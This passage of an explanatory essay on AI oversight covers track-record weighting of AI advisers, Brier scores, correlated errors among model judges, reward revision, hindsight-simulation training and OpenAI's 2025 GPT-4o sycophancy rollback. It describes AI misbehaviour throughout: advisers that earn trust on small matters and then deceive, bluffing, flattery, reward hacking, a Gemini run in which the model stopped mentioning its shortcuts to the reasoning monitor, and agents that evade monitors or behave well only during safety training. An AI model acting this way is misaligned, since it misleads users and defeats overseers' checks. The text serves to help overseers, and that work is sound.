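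The bound does not require that advisers err independently or that the future resembles the past. It would hold even if an opponent picked the questions. It can assume so little because it only compares the overseer with the best adviser. If the best of three makes 100 mistakes, the bound allows the overseer 244. (Following one adviser at random, with probability proportional to its weight, lowers the multiple of m from 2.41 to 1.39 on average.)

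It does assume that every mistake is equally serious and that the overseer learns the truth after every question. Convincing errors violate the second assumption. Suppose A makes six persuasive errors and B makes three clumsy ones, and the overseer discovers only one of A's but all of B's. A's weight falls to 1/2 and B's to 1/8, so A has four times B's influence despite making twice as many errors. Building the record from random checks, as with the earlier error-rate estimates, avoids rewarding persuasiveness this way.

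An overseer with only one AI also needs something else in the vote to shift weight towards, such as their own unaided judgement or a standing rule like "reject any proof that nobody has checked".

### Scoring confidence as well as correctness

An AI that calls a false lemma certain does more damage than one that says it has not checked the lemma, yet under weighted majority both lose half their weight. The overseer can separate them by asking for a probability c that the answer is right. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is then

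(c − o)²,

where o is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 55% | 0.2025 | 0.3025 |

The penalty for the confident error is three times the penalty for the hesitant one. An adviser that always gives 55% confidence also scores badly, even when it is right.

Squaring the difference rewards an adviser for reporting its actual chance of being right. If an answer has a probability q of being right, the expected score is (c − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when c equals q. An adviser with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.21 if it reports 70% and 0.2725 if it reports 95%. Without the square, its best report would be 100%, because the expected penalty would keep falling as c rose.

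To combine the score with the weights, the overseer can multiply an adviser's weight by one half raised to the power of its Brier score. An adviser that gives a wrong answer with 95% confidence then keeps 53% of its weight, and one that does so with 55% confidence keeps 81%. An isolated confident error is weak evidence of bad calibration, since a well-calibrated adviser that reports 95% confidence will be wrong about one time in twenty. The reported confidence should appear next to the answer, because an AI could report 60% and still write a proof that sounds certain, and an evaluator who sees only the proof will react to how it sounds.

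### Which past answers count

A record is useful only if the past tasks resemble the next one. Suppose an AI has failed 10 of 100 checked proofs in other fields and 2 of 4 in representation theory. The overseer could put the chance of an error in its next representation theory proof at 10% or 50%, depending on which record they use. They can combine the two records with a beta-binomial model. If they treat the results from other fields as worth ten checks in this one, with one failure, the estimate is 3/14, or about 21%. If they count all 100 outside checks in full, it is 12/104, or about 12%. The choice depends on how alike they judge the fields to be for this AI, and they can revise it as more checks come in.

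People tend to make that judgement by asking what humans find alike. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, against 67% for people, and its success on a problem was unrelated to how hard people found that problem. The 911 participants who predicted its performance still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard. They also lost more confidence when they saw it fail an easy problem than a hard one. That would be sensible for a human pupil, because someone who can't do easy problems will rarely manage hard ones. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, but the experiment concerns the people making the predictions.

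People also use subject matter as a guide. As Dreyfuss and Raux summarise it, *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) found that people carry conclusions over from mathematics to physics but not from mathematics to literature. It also found that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose to give them. An impressive answer leads people to give the model other tasks, some of which it does badly.

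A better definition of similarity is based on the AI's past errors. If most of its failed proofs cite a result that doesn't exist, "relies on a citation" is a more useful category than "representation theory". Overseers should choose the categories before looking at the answer they are judging, or they will be tempted to pick the one in which the AI has the best record.

### When a new version replaces the old one

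Developers replace models every few months, so a track record may describe a system that no longer exists. A change of tools, such as adding web search, can also make a record outdated.

Plain weighted majority adapts slowly to such changes. An adviser that made 20 mistakes before an update has a weight of about one millionth. Even if the new version is perfect, a rival with a clean record has to make 20 mistakes before their weights are equal. Littlestone and Warmuth describe a variant that never lets a weight fall below a threshold, so an improved adviser can recover quickly. If the best adviser changes over time, the variant's mistake bound adds up the mistakes of whichever adviser was best in each period, plus a term for each period that grows with the logarithm of n. The bound holds even if the overseer doesn't know when the changes happened.

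Developers announce most new versions, so overseers often know when a model has changed and can discount its old record instead of erasing it. Suppose the old version failed 10 of 200 checks, and the new one fails 3 of its first 20. Pooling all the checks gives an error rate of 13/220, or 5.9%. Counting each old check as a tenth of a new one gives 4/40, or 10%. A heavier discount makes sense after a change of training method than after a small fix.

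Testing the new version on the old version's known errors takes little effort and is worth doing. A failure is informative, but a pass is less so if the errors were public, because the developer may have trained the new model on them.

### Advisers that share blind spots

Consulting several AIs gives less protection against a convincing error when they make the same mistakes, and recent measurements suggest that they often do.

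*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, and the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was sometimes wrong even then.

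Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the overlap. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label from 100 human annotators served as ground truth. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

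independent ones. The measured φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, although independent judges of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong in about 0.02% of such cases. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

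Kohli also weighted each judge's vote by its measured accuracy, which raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. The judges' error rates ran only from 28% to 36%, so their weights were nearly equal. Halving a judge's weight after each mistake would have separated them much faster. The best judge made about 282 errors and the runner-up 299, so by the end the best would have outweighed the runner-up by 2¹⁷, or about 131,000 to one, and the overseer would have been following one judge. That would have changed little on these sentences, because the best judge scored 71.8%. But on another of Kohli's datasets, the best judge scored 84.2% and the panel 77.7%. The weighted majority bound still holds when the judges' errors are correlated, but the overseer can no longer expect to do much better than the best adviser.

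Copies of one model can also distort the vote. If the overseer adds three copies of B to the earlier example, the four Bs have a combined weight of 2 and outvote A, although the copies add no information. Splitting one starting weight among the copies fixes this, but it is harder to work out which models count as copies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models from Google and the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, with no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. Among Kohli's judges, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers, so an overseer should group models by their measured errors rather than by developer.

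Choosing a checker from another developer may therefore bring less protection than it appears to. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two evaluators both accept a false claim. If their false acceptance rates are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the shared rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

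If two evaluators each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, they will both accept 1% of those claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they will both accept 4.2%, and at 0.26, 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one evaluator with one that accepts only 5% of false claims lowers the shared rate to 2.9%, so in this example a more accurate second evaluator helps more than a less correlated one.

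Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, reading each model's verdict with a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the shared false acceptance rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

An overseer can detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. For example, the overseer can ask two models, separately, whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, both must have accepted a false one. The overseer can repeat this with opposing claims whose truth nobody knows, and the share of pairs where both models accept both claims is a minimum for their shared false acceptance rate. The test misses errors where both models accept the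 same false claim and reject its opposite, and those errors are the most likely to convince an evaluator.

### Trust earned on small matters and spent on a large one

The advisers discussed so far made mistakes unintentionally, but economists have also studied advisers who care about their record. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. Accurate advice builds a reputation, which is valuable to both honest and dishonest advisers. At some point, a dishonest adviser may gain more by using that reputation to deceive than by preserving it.

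A calculation simpler than Sobel's models shows when a dishonest adviser would lie. Suppose each period of being trusted is worth 1 to an adviser with hidden aims, and each later period counts for 90% as much as the one before. Staying honest forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. A lie that gains G but ends the relationship is worth telling only if G is greater than 10. Below that, the dishonest adviser behaves just like an honest one, so a thousand correct answers on small matters are no evidence about which kind it is. Weighted majority would give it nearly all the vote by the time a large matter came up, and would halve its weight only after the lie had done its damage.

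An adviser is more dangerous when it has little future use for its reputation. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) showed that slight uncertainty about a player's motives can be enough to make a reputation worth keeping up in all but possibly the last few encounters. For an AI with hidden aims, those last encounters might come just before its developer replaces it.

*Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to advisers whose own information is noisy. Because honest advisers are then sometimes wrong, a dishonest one can mislead people repeatedly without ever being fully found out. Suppose honest advisers are wrong 10% of the time and a dishonest one lies often enough to be wrong 20% of the time. An overseer who initially sees a 5% chance that the adviser is dishonest would raise it to only 9.5% after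 one error. If the adviser is dishonest, reaching 95% would take about 130 checked answers on average, about 26 of them wrong.

How far this applies to AI depends on whether a model has aims beyond the current answer. A model that doesn't plan across conversations has no reputation to protect and no reason to wait. But even an honest model's record on small tasks can mislead, because small tasks are usually easier. Five hundred correct fixes to a website's layout are weak evidence that an AI will move a hospital's patient records safely.

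One response is to halve an adviser's weight once for every unit of damage a mistake causes, so a mistake that does ten units of damage leaves the adviser with about a thousandth of its previous weight. This penalty still comes only after the first betrayal. The overseer can act before then by limiting how much can depend on any single unchecked answer. In the example above, keeping the possible gain below 10 removes the temptation to betray.

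Overseers can also use unannounced checks. Suppose a check stops a lie before anyone acts on it with probability q, and the adviser gains nothing when that happens. The adviser then benefits from lying only when (1 − q)G is greater than 10. Checking half of all answers raises the gain needed to make lying worthwhile from 10 to 20. For a decision that offers a gain of 1,000, the overseer would have to check at least 99% of the time. A fixed rate of spot checks is therefore a poor defence against a rare, large betrayal, and overseers should raise the rate towards 100% as the stakes rise. Checks also have to be hard to predict, because an adviser that can tell which answers the overseer will check can be honest on those alone and keep a perfect record.

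### What people do after seeing an error

People often depart from these rules, and not always in the same direction. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with a total of 2,367 participants. In the first, participants played a business school admissions officer and predicted how well real applicants had done on the course. One group watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and saw the true results, another made 15 predictions themselves and saw the results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a cash bonus on ten new applicants.

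The model predicted more accurately than people in every study. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on the admissions task and 90–97% larger on a task ranking US states by airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it. Of those who saw both sets of predictions, 83% saw the model do better, and even those participants chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's predictions. Participants who had seen only their own errors had an average confidence of 2.47 in their own predictions, compared with 2.70 in the control group, which was not a statistically significant difference.

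Track-record weighting would have favoured the model for nearly everyone who saw both records, but participants were right to lower their expectations of it. In the larger airline study, people who had seen neither record expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right. Those who had seen it perform expected 15, and it actually got about 6 right. Expectations of people also halved, from about 17 states to 8 among those who had seen only their own results, while people actually got about 2 right. Participants went wrong in comparing the two, because an adviser's error is a reason to switch only if the alternative is better, and people did worse than the model.

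In a more recent experiment, people seemed to react too weakly to an AI's errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool drawing ten diagrams, with one, three or five failures. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves and earning 50 cents for each success. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. Someone who took the success rates they saw at face value and did not mind risk would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. People may have bid less overall because they doubted their own instructions, and ten diagrams are a small sample, but neither seems enough to explain why four extra failures lowered the bids by only 6 cents instead of 20.

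The same experiment complicates the finding that people punish easy mistakes more. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. A questionnaire about how useful participants expected AI to be did show a small effect. The evidence from real use is stronger. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot, some of which misread the question as a person might and others as few people would. Parents rated both kinds equally useless, but 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles after the stranger errors, compared with 49% after the more human ones.

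Presentation also affected how well people learned from a record. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, participants chose 60 times whether to delegate a mathematics problem to an AI or to a person, and saw the outcome each time. The AI was better than the person on one labelled set of problems and worse on the other. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants ended up using it only where it was better, compared with 73% when it appeared as a neutral "black box".

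The order and timing of an AI's mistakes affect how much people trust it. Under plain weighted majority, by contrast, one mistake in 50 answers lowers the AI's final weight by the same amount whether it came first or last. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found in an exploratory analysis that people trusted the AI less on the task right after it misled them, and that their own performance then suffered. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that as few as five badly calibrated answers reduced trust over many later interactions. Confidently wrong answers notably damaged trust, which partly matches the Brier score's heavy penalty for confident errors. When the AI was badly calibrated on one type of question, people trusted it less on that type, as if they kept a separate record for each.

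People may forgive an error if they expect the AI to learn from it. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) propose that mistakes can increase trust when people see them as chances for an algorithm to improve. That trust is misplaced if the AI doesn't improve. A chatbot can apologise and correct itself within a conversation, but it can give the same wrong answer to the same question the next day unless the product stores the correction or the developer retrains the model.

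## Changing the reward after the truth is known

A developer who wants an AI to learn from an exposed error has to change its training. Retroactive reward revision means changing the reward an answer earned, or the rule used to assign it, after the truth is known. The developer can relabel the answer, retrain the reward model, withhold rewards until the outcome is clear, or go back to an earlier version of the AI.

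### Four ways to revise a reward

Suppose an evaluator preferred a false proof to an honest statement that the model could not solve the problem. To relabel this comparison, the developer finds it in the training data and marks the honest answer as the better one. The developer then refits the reward model to the corrected data and trains the AI again, because correcting the data does not by itself change a model that has already been trained.

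One swapped verdict changes very little. In the earlier example, evaluators preferred polished false proofs 73 times in 100, which put those proofs one point ahead in the reward model. If the developer finds and swaps ten of those verdicts, the preference falls to 63 in 100 and the lead to ln(63/37), or about 0.53 points. Removing the lead takes 23 swaps, and giving honest answers a one-point lead takes 46. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports similar robustness in reward models trained on a public set of human preferences with some of the verdicts swapped at random. To halve the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers, the experimenters had to swap about 16% of the verdicts for a small reward model and 33% for a larger one. Like scattered mistakes by evaluators, scattered corrections will therefore have little effect on a reward model.

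Looking for the other bad verdicts by hand is slow, so *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) automates the search. The method leaves a comparison at full weight if the model in training ranks the two answers the same way as the verdict, and adjusts only the comparisons that the model ranks the other way. With 10–30% of the verdicts flipped, it produced a model whose answers beat those of a standard model trained on clean verdicts. That is impressive for random errors, but the method can miss convincing ones. If the model and the evaluator both rank a polished false proof above a correct one, the bad verdict keeps its full weight.

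Developers can also relabel one step of an answer. They often label steps automatically, by having a model continue from each step several times and counting how often it reaches the right final answer. A false step can then get credit because a later step corrected it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to find such corrections, and counts any attempt that contains one as a failure for the false step, even though the attempt reached the right final answer.

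Retraining the reward model has a wider effect because it also changes the scores of answers that nobody has looked at. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) describes one method. The developer takes the comparisons on which the reward model is most confident, generates altered versions of the answers, and keeps the versions that the reward model ranks wrongly. The developer then adds these, correctly labeled, to the original data and trains a new reward model from scratch. Finally, the developer must train the AI against the new reward model, since the AI learned its habits from the old one.

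The new reward model may have flaws of its own. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers retrained a reward model on the exploits an AI had found in it. When they trained the AI against the new version, its scores on a separate benchmark, MindEval, rose and then fell, while its scores from the reward model kept rising. The AI was again exploiting the reward model, mostly in ways that had not appeared the first time.

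A developer can avoid having to take back a reward by storing the answer and assigning the reward only after a test, a purchase or an expert's review shows whether the answer was right. This works well for a software patch that a test suite can check in minutes, but badly for medical advice whose effects take years to appear. The AI may also have changed a great deal by the time the developer assigns the reward.

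Returning to an earlier version is the quickest remedy for an AI already in use. The developer restores a copy saved before the faulty training, works out what went wrong and trains a replacement. Restoring the old copy removes the bad habit along with anything useful the AI learned in the same period. The habit will probably come back if the developer trains the replacement with the same reward.

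### When bluffing stops paying

A model bluffs when it doesn't know the answer but gives one as if it did. Whether revision discourages this depends on how often overseers expose bluffs and how much exposure costs. Let an unexposed convincing error earn 1 and an exposed one cost L, and let admitting uncertainty earn a. (In earlier sections, a was the share of right answers that evaluators accept.) If x is the chance of exposure, a bluff earns on average

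(1 − x)·1 − x·L = 1 − x(1 + L).

Bluffing loses when this is less than a, which happens when

x > (1 − a) / (1 + L).

| Cost of an exposed error (L) | Threshold if admitting uncertainty earns 0.2 | Threshold if admitting uncertainty earns 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 25% |
| 3 | 20% | 12.5% |
| 7 | 10% | 6.3% |

The model doesn't have to work any of this out. Training makes whichever behaviour earns more on average more common.

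Exposures count towards x only if they happen in time to change the reward. Suppose that each month overseers expose 5% of the convincing errors that remain unexposed. After three months they will have exposed 14%, which is enough to make bluffing a losing strategy if L is 7 and a is 0.2. If L is 1 and a is still 0.2, the developer has to keep revising rewards for ten months, and by then a newer model may have replaced the one that bluffed.

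The chance of exposure also varies between questions. If half of a model's bluffs concern arithmetic, where overseers expose 75% of them, and half concern obscure case law, where overseers expose 5%, the average is 40%, right at the threshold for an L of 1. But a bluff about case law still earns 0.9 on average, and one about arithmetic loses 0.5, so training will teach the model to bluff only about case law.

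A very high L would seem to solve the problem, but it also punishes honest guesses. If the model's answer has a chance p of being right, its average reward is

1 − (1 − p)·x·(1 + L).

With an L of 7 and a 50% chance of exposure, an answer that is right 80% of the time earns 0.2 on average, no more than admitting uncertainty. If overseers also mark 5% of right answers as wrong, perhaps because of a faulty answer key, the average falls to −0.12. The model would then learn to withhold answers that are right 80% of the time. With the same error rate but an L of 1, such an answer would earn 0.72.

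### RLHS and simulated hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a way to reward answers by their outcomes without waiting for the outcomes to happen. The method is meant for advice whose value depends on what people do with it.

Liang and colleagues define the value of advice to a user as a discounted sum of rewards over the period that follows the conversation,

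U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The user's foresight value is the average U that they expect, given what they believe when the conversation ends. The hindsight value is the average U according to a simulator that predicts what will actually happen. Ordinary RLHF asks for a rating at the end of the conversation and so rewards foresight value, which the AI can raise by making the user too optimistic.

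Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on sale has it. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. A chatbot falsely says that one set has 8K, and the shopper is 95% sure that this is true. The foresight value of buying it is 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.9, so the lie gets a higher rating than the truth, which leads to no purchase and a value of 0. The hindsight value of the lie is −1, so the truth gets the higher rating.

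Training with RLHS works as follows.

1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. A language model acting as the simulator predicts the outcome, such as whether the product has the feature the customer needed.
3. An evaluator sees the outcome and only then chooses between this conversation and one with another chatbot.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on these choices in the same way as in RLHF.

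The experiments covered three kinds of advice: shopping in an online marketplace, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. Each had ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants. For each conversation, the researchers generated three options, each with a price and eight features that were marked as present, absent or unspecified. Only the chatbot could see this information, so the customer had to ask for it. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B played both the evaluator and the simulator. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each kind of advice, used 1,000 of them for validation, and kept 1,200 other examples for testing.

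True utility depended on the customer's purchase, regardless of what the customer thought of it. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that lacked the required feature scored −1. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when a suitable option was available for $800 scored 0.8.

In the marketplace experiment, Llama-2-7B trained with a reward model on immediate feedback had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71, so customers would have done much better by never buying anything. Training on hindsight feedback, given after a simulated outcome, lowered the rating to 0.41 but raised the true utility to 0.18. Training directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, gave a similar result, with true utility rising from −0.51 to 0.18. In the restaurant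 and course experiments, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility, while hindsight feedback raised true utility.

Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks. On the hallucination tests in the benchmark TrustLLM, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after marketplace training with immediate feedback and 0.50 after marketplace training with hindsight.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, using ten shopping scenarios. For each scenario, ten participants consulted a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten one trained with hindsight. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the service out of 5. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirements and could return it. Finally, everyone gave a second rating.

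| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An RLHF developer would normally see only the first row, which does not show that one chatbot was much worse than the other. Participants' immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot, but not for the other one. Their satisfaction became a usable signal again once training no longer rewarded the chatbot for inflating it.

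The training data came from simulated customers, so the results also depend on how closely those customers resemble people. In a separate check of ten scenarios, with 30 participants for each, the evaluator model always preferred the same one of two shops as the majority of participants. Its buying decisions matched theirs 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, though. An evaluator with a true agreement rate of 75% would still match the majority in all ten about 6% of the time.

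### Whether the simulator has to be accurate

Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator removes the incentive to mislead, because the simulator does not take the conversation as input. The chatbot can change what the customer believes about a television but not what the simulator predicts about it, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the facts.

Most of the benefit remained when the 70B simulator was replaced with the chatbot's own model, Llama-2-7B, which predicts outcomes less accurately. True utility was 0.12 with the smaller model, compared with 0.18 with the 70B simulator and −0.71 with immediate feedback. This holds at least for a question as simple as whether a product has a listed feature.

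A small calculation shows why. Suppose the simulator correctly reports a bad purchase with probability h, and consider the shopper who needs an 8K television when none is on sale. A lie that leads to a purchase earns (1 − h) − h, or 1 − 2h, on average, and the truth earns 0. The lie earns −0.8 when h is 90% and −0.2 when h is 60%. Random mistakes weaken the incentive to be honest, but it survives as long as the simulator is right more often than wrong.

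Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous. A simulator might be accurate about most listings but assume, 70% of the time, that an unspecified feature is present. If the feature is usually absent, recommending those products and confidently claiming they have it earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, which is more than the honest answer earns. The chatbot cannot influence the simulator's mistakes, but it can steer customers towards the products the simulator is wrong about. So the claim holds in a weaker form. The simulator can be inaccurate overall, but it has to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones more often than not for each kind of claim the AI might make.

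The mathematical guarantee in *RLHS* does not cover this case. It limits the error that comes from watching only the first N steps of the future to

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards in one step. If γ is 0.9 and the rewards range from 0 to 1, the limit is 1.09 for 20 steps and 0.05 for 50. The bound allows for a future cut short, but it assumes that the part the evaluator sees is true.

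Information the evaluator doesn't see can matter as much as accuracy. Liang and colleagues describe a failure case in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot recommended one for $950 as the only suitable option and did not mention another for $770. The customer learned that the purchase had adjustable racks, so had no reason to complain. The purchase still scored 770/950, or 0.81, on the utility formula, so the omission did much less harm than an outright lie would have. Oracle hindsight, a version of the method that reveals all the outcome information, would have exposed the omission.

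Simulation is also much easier for shopping than for mathematics. The features of a television are in a table, so the simulator can look up whether the purchase was good. To simulate what happens when someone relies on a new proof, the simulator would first have to know whether the proof is right, which is the question the overseer needed help with.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered the difference between immediate approval and real value when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update, released on 24 and 25 April, made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night,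 the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update included several changes, among them a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

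Changes to the reward that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user approval scores them 0.4 and 0.9. The flattering answer gets the higher total once approval makes up more than 0.2/0.7, or about 29%, of the reward. Two changes that each move 15% of the weight to approval both leave the frank answer ahead when tested alone. Together they move 30%, and training starts to favour the flattering answer.

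Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare two versions on real users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. But these users were giving much the same kind of approval that had helped to train the model, so the test missed the same problem as the reward did. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reaction, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

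After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over issues such as deception, hallucination and personality, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users, more weight on hands-on testing, better evaluations and clearer announcements of updates, including small ones.

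OpenAI took the sycophantic model out of use within days by restoring the old version, long before it could have relabelled the ratings behind the model. But it still had to decide how much weight to give thumbs-up ratings in the next update. Relabelling would not have solved that problem, because a user who gives a thumbs-up to a flattering answer has accurately reported liking it. OpenAI's mistake was to rely too heavily on whether people liked an answer as evidence that it was good for them.

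### A penalty also rewards being hard to catch

Overseers can penalise only the errors they discover, so an AI can avoid the penalty either by being right or by making its errors harder to find. The earlier formula for the average reward, 1 − (1 − p)·x·(1 + L), shows how strongly training favours each. Raising the chance p of being right by one percentage point adds x(1 + L)/100 to the reward. Lowering the chance x of exposure by one point adds (1 − p)(1 + L)/100. The second gain is larger whenever

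1 − p > x,

that is, whenever the AI's error rate exceeds the chance that overseers expose an error.

If an AI is right half the time, overseers expose 20% of its errors, and the penalty L is 7, then ten more percentage points of accuracy add 0.16 to its average reward, while ten fewer points of exposure add 0.40. With an L of 1, the gains are 0.04 and 0.10. The ratio is 2.5 in both cases because L cancels out. A harsher penalty therefore makes admitting uncertainty more attractive relative to bluffing, without making accuracy more attractive relative to concealment. To change that balance, overseers have to expose more errors or help the AI make fewer.

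In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) makes a more general version of this argument about AI agents that earn rewards for completing a mission and penalties when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. If breaking a rule still earns more reward on average after penalties, training can favour agents that treat the rule as an obstacle to get around instead of as evidence of what people want. Further training may then make the agent better at evading the monitor, and so less safe. Baum accepts that a better monitor can help, but objects that it starts a contest in which the overseer may be unable to tolerate even one loss.

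*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Shortcuts here are ways of passing a task's checks without doing the task properly. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training. Anyone judging by the reasoning alone would have concluded that the model was behaving much better. But features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

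If the 26% increase reflects a real increase in shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model took silently would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it discussed openly would have fallen only from 89 to 80, so the model was not mainly giving up shortcuts.

After Google stopped the reward from depending on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a similar run, which supports the company's explanation. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about them, but weaker evidence about the 26% increase, which might have happened anyway as the model got better at earning rewards. The run was also small and wasn't used for any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger runs.

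### Checks kept out of training

Google responds by not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, so that the reasoning remains useful for finding problems. Overseers can extend this idea by using some checks to help set the reward and keeping the results of others out of training, so that those only measure how the AI behaves. If the AI improves only on the checks that affect its reward, it has probably learned to satisfy those checks rather than to behave better.

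An overseer who uses a measuring check to find a problem still has to act on it, which creates some selection for models that can fool the check. But rejecting a whole model creates far less of this selection than rewarding millions of individual answers. Suppose 20% of training runs produce an honest model, which always passes the check, and 80% produce a deceptive one, which passes 10% of the time. If the overseer only discards the runs that fail, 71% of the models that pass will be honest (0.20 out of 0.28). If training against the check instead taught deceptive models to pass 90% of the time, only 22% of the passing models would be honest. Discarding runs can still make a check less reliable if the overseer keeps adjusting the training until a model passes.

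A separate check also works only if the overseer takes its results seriously. OpenAI's expert testers, whose judgments were not part of the reward for GPT-4o, were rightly uneasy about the model, but the company gave more weight to users' approval. Baum adds that an AI able to distinguish safety training from ordinary tasks may learn to follow safety rules only during safety training, so a separate check has to resemble ordinary use.

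Overseers can also raise the reward for admitting uncertainty. If it rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the bluffing threshold for an L of 1 falls from 40% to 20%. But the AI will also decline more questions. If overseers expose 40% of its errors, it will now earn more by declining whenever its answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. Overseers may want that for legal or medical questions, but it would be irritating in an AI that suggests titles for a novel.

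Overseers can also rely on checks that are hard to satisfy without being right. An AI has far less room to hide errors in a computer-checked proof than in an argument judged by a reader's impression, provided that someone has confirmed that the proof establishes the intended theorem. In the inequality above, such checks raise x towards 100%, which makes accuracy the more rewarding improvement for almost any AI. But they are scarcest for the questions where overseers are easiest to persuade.

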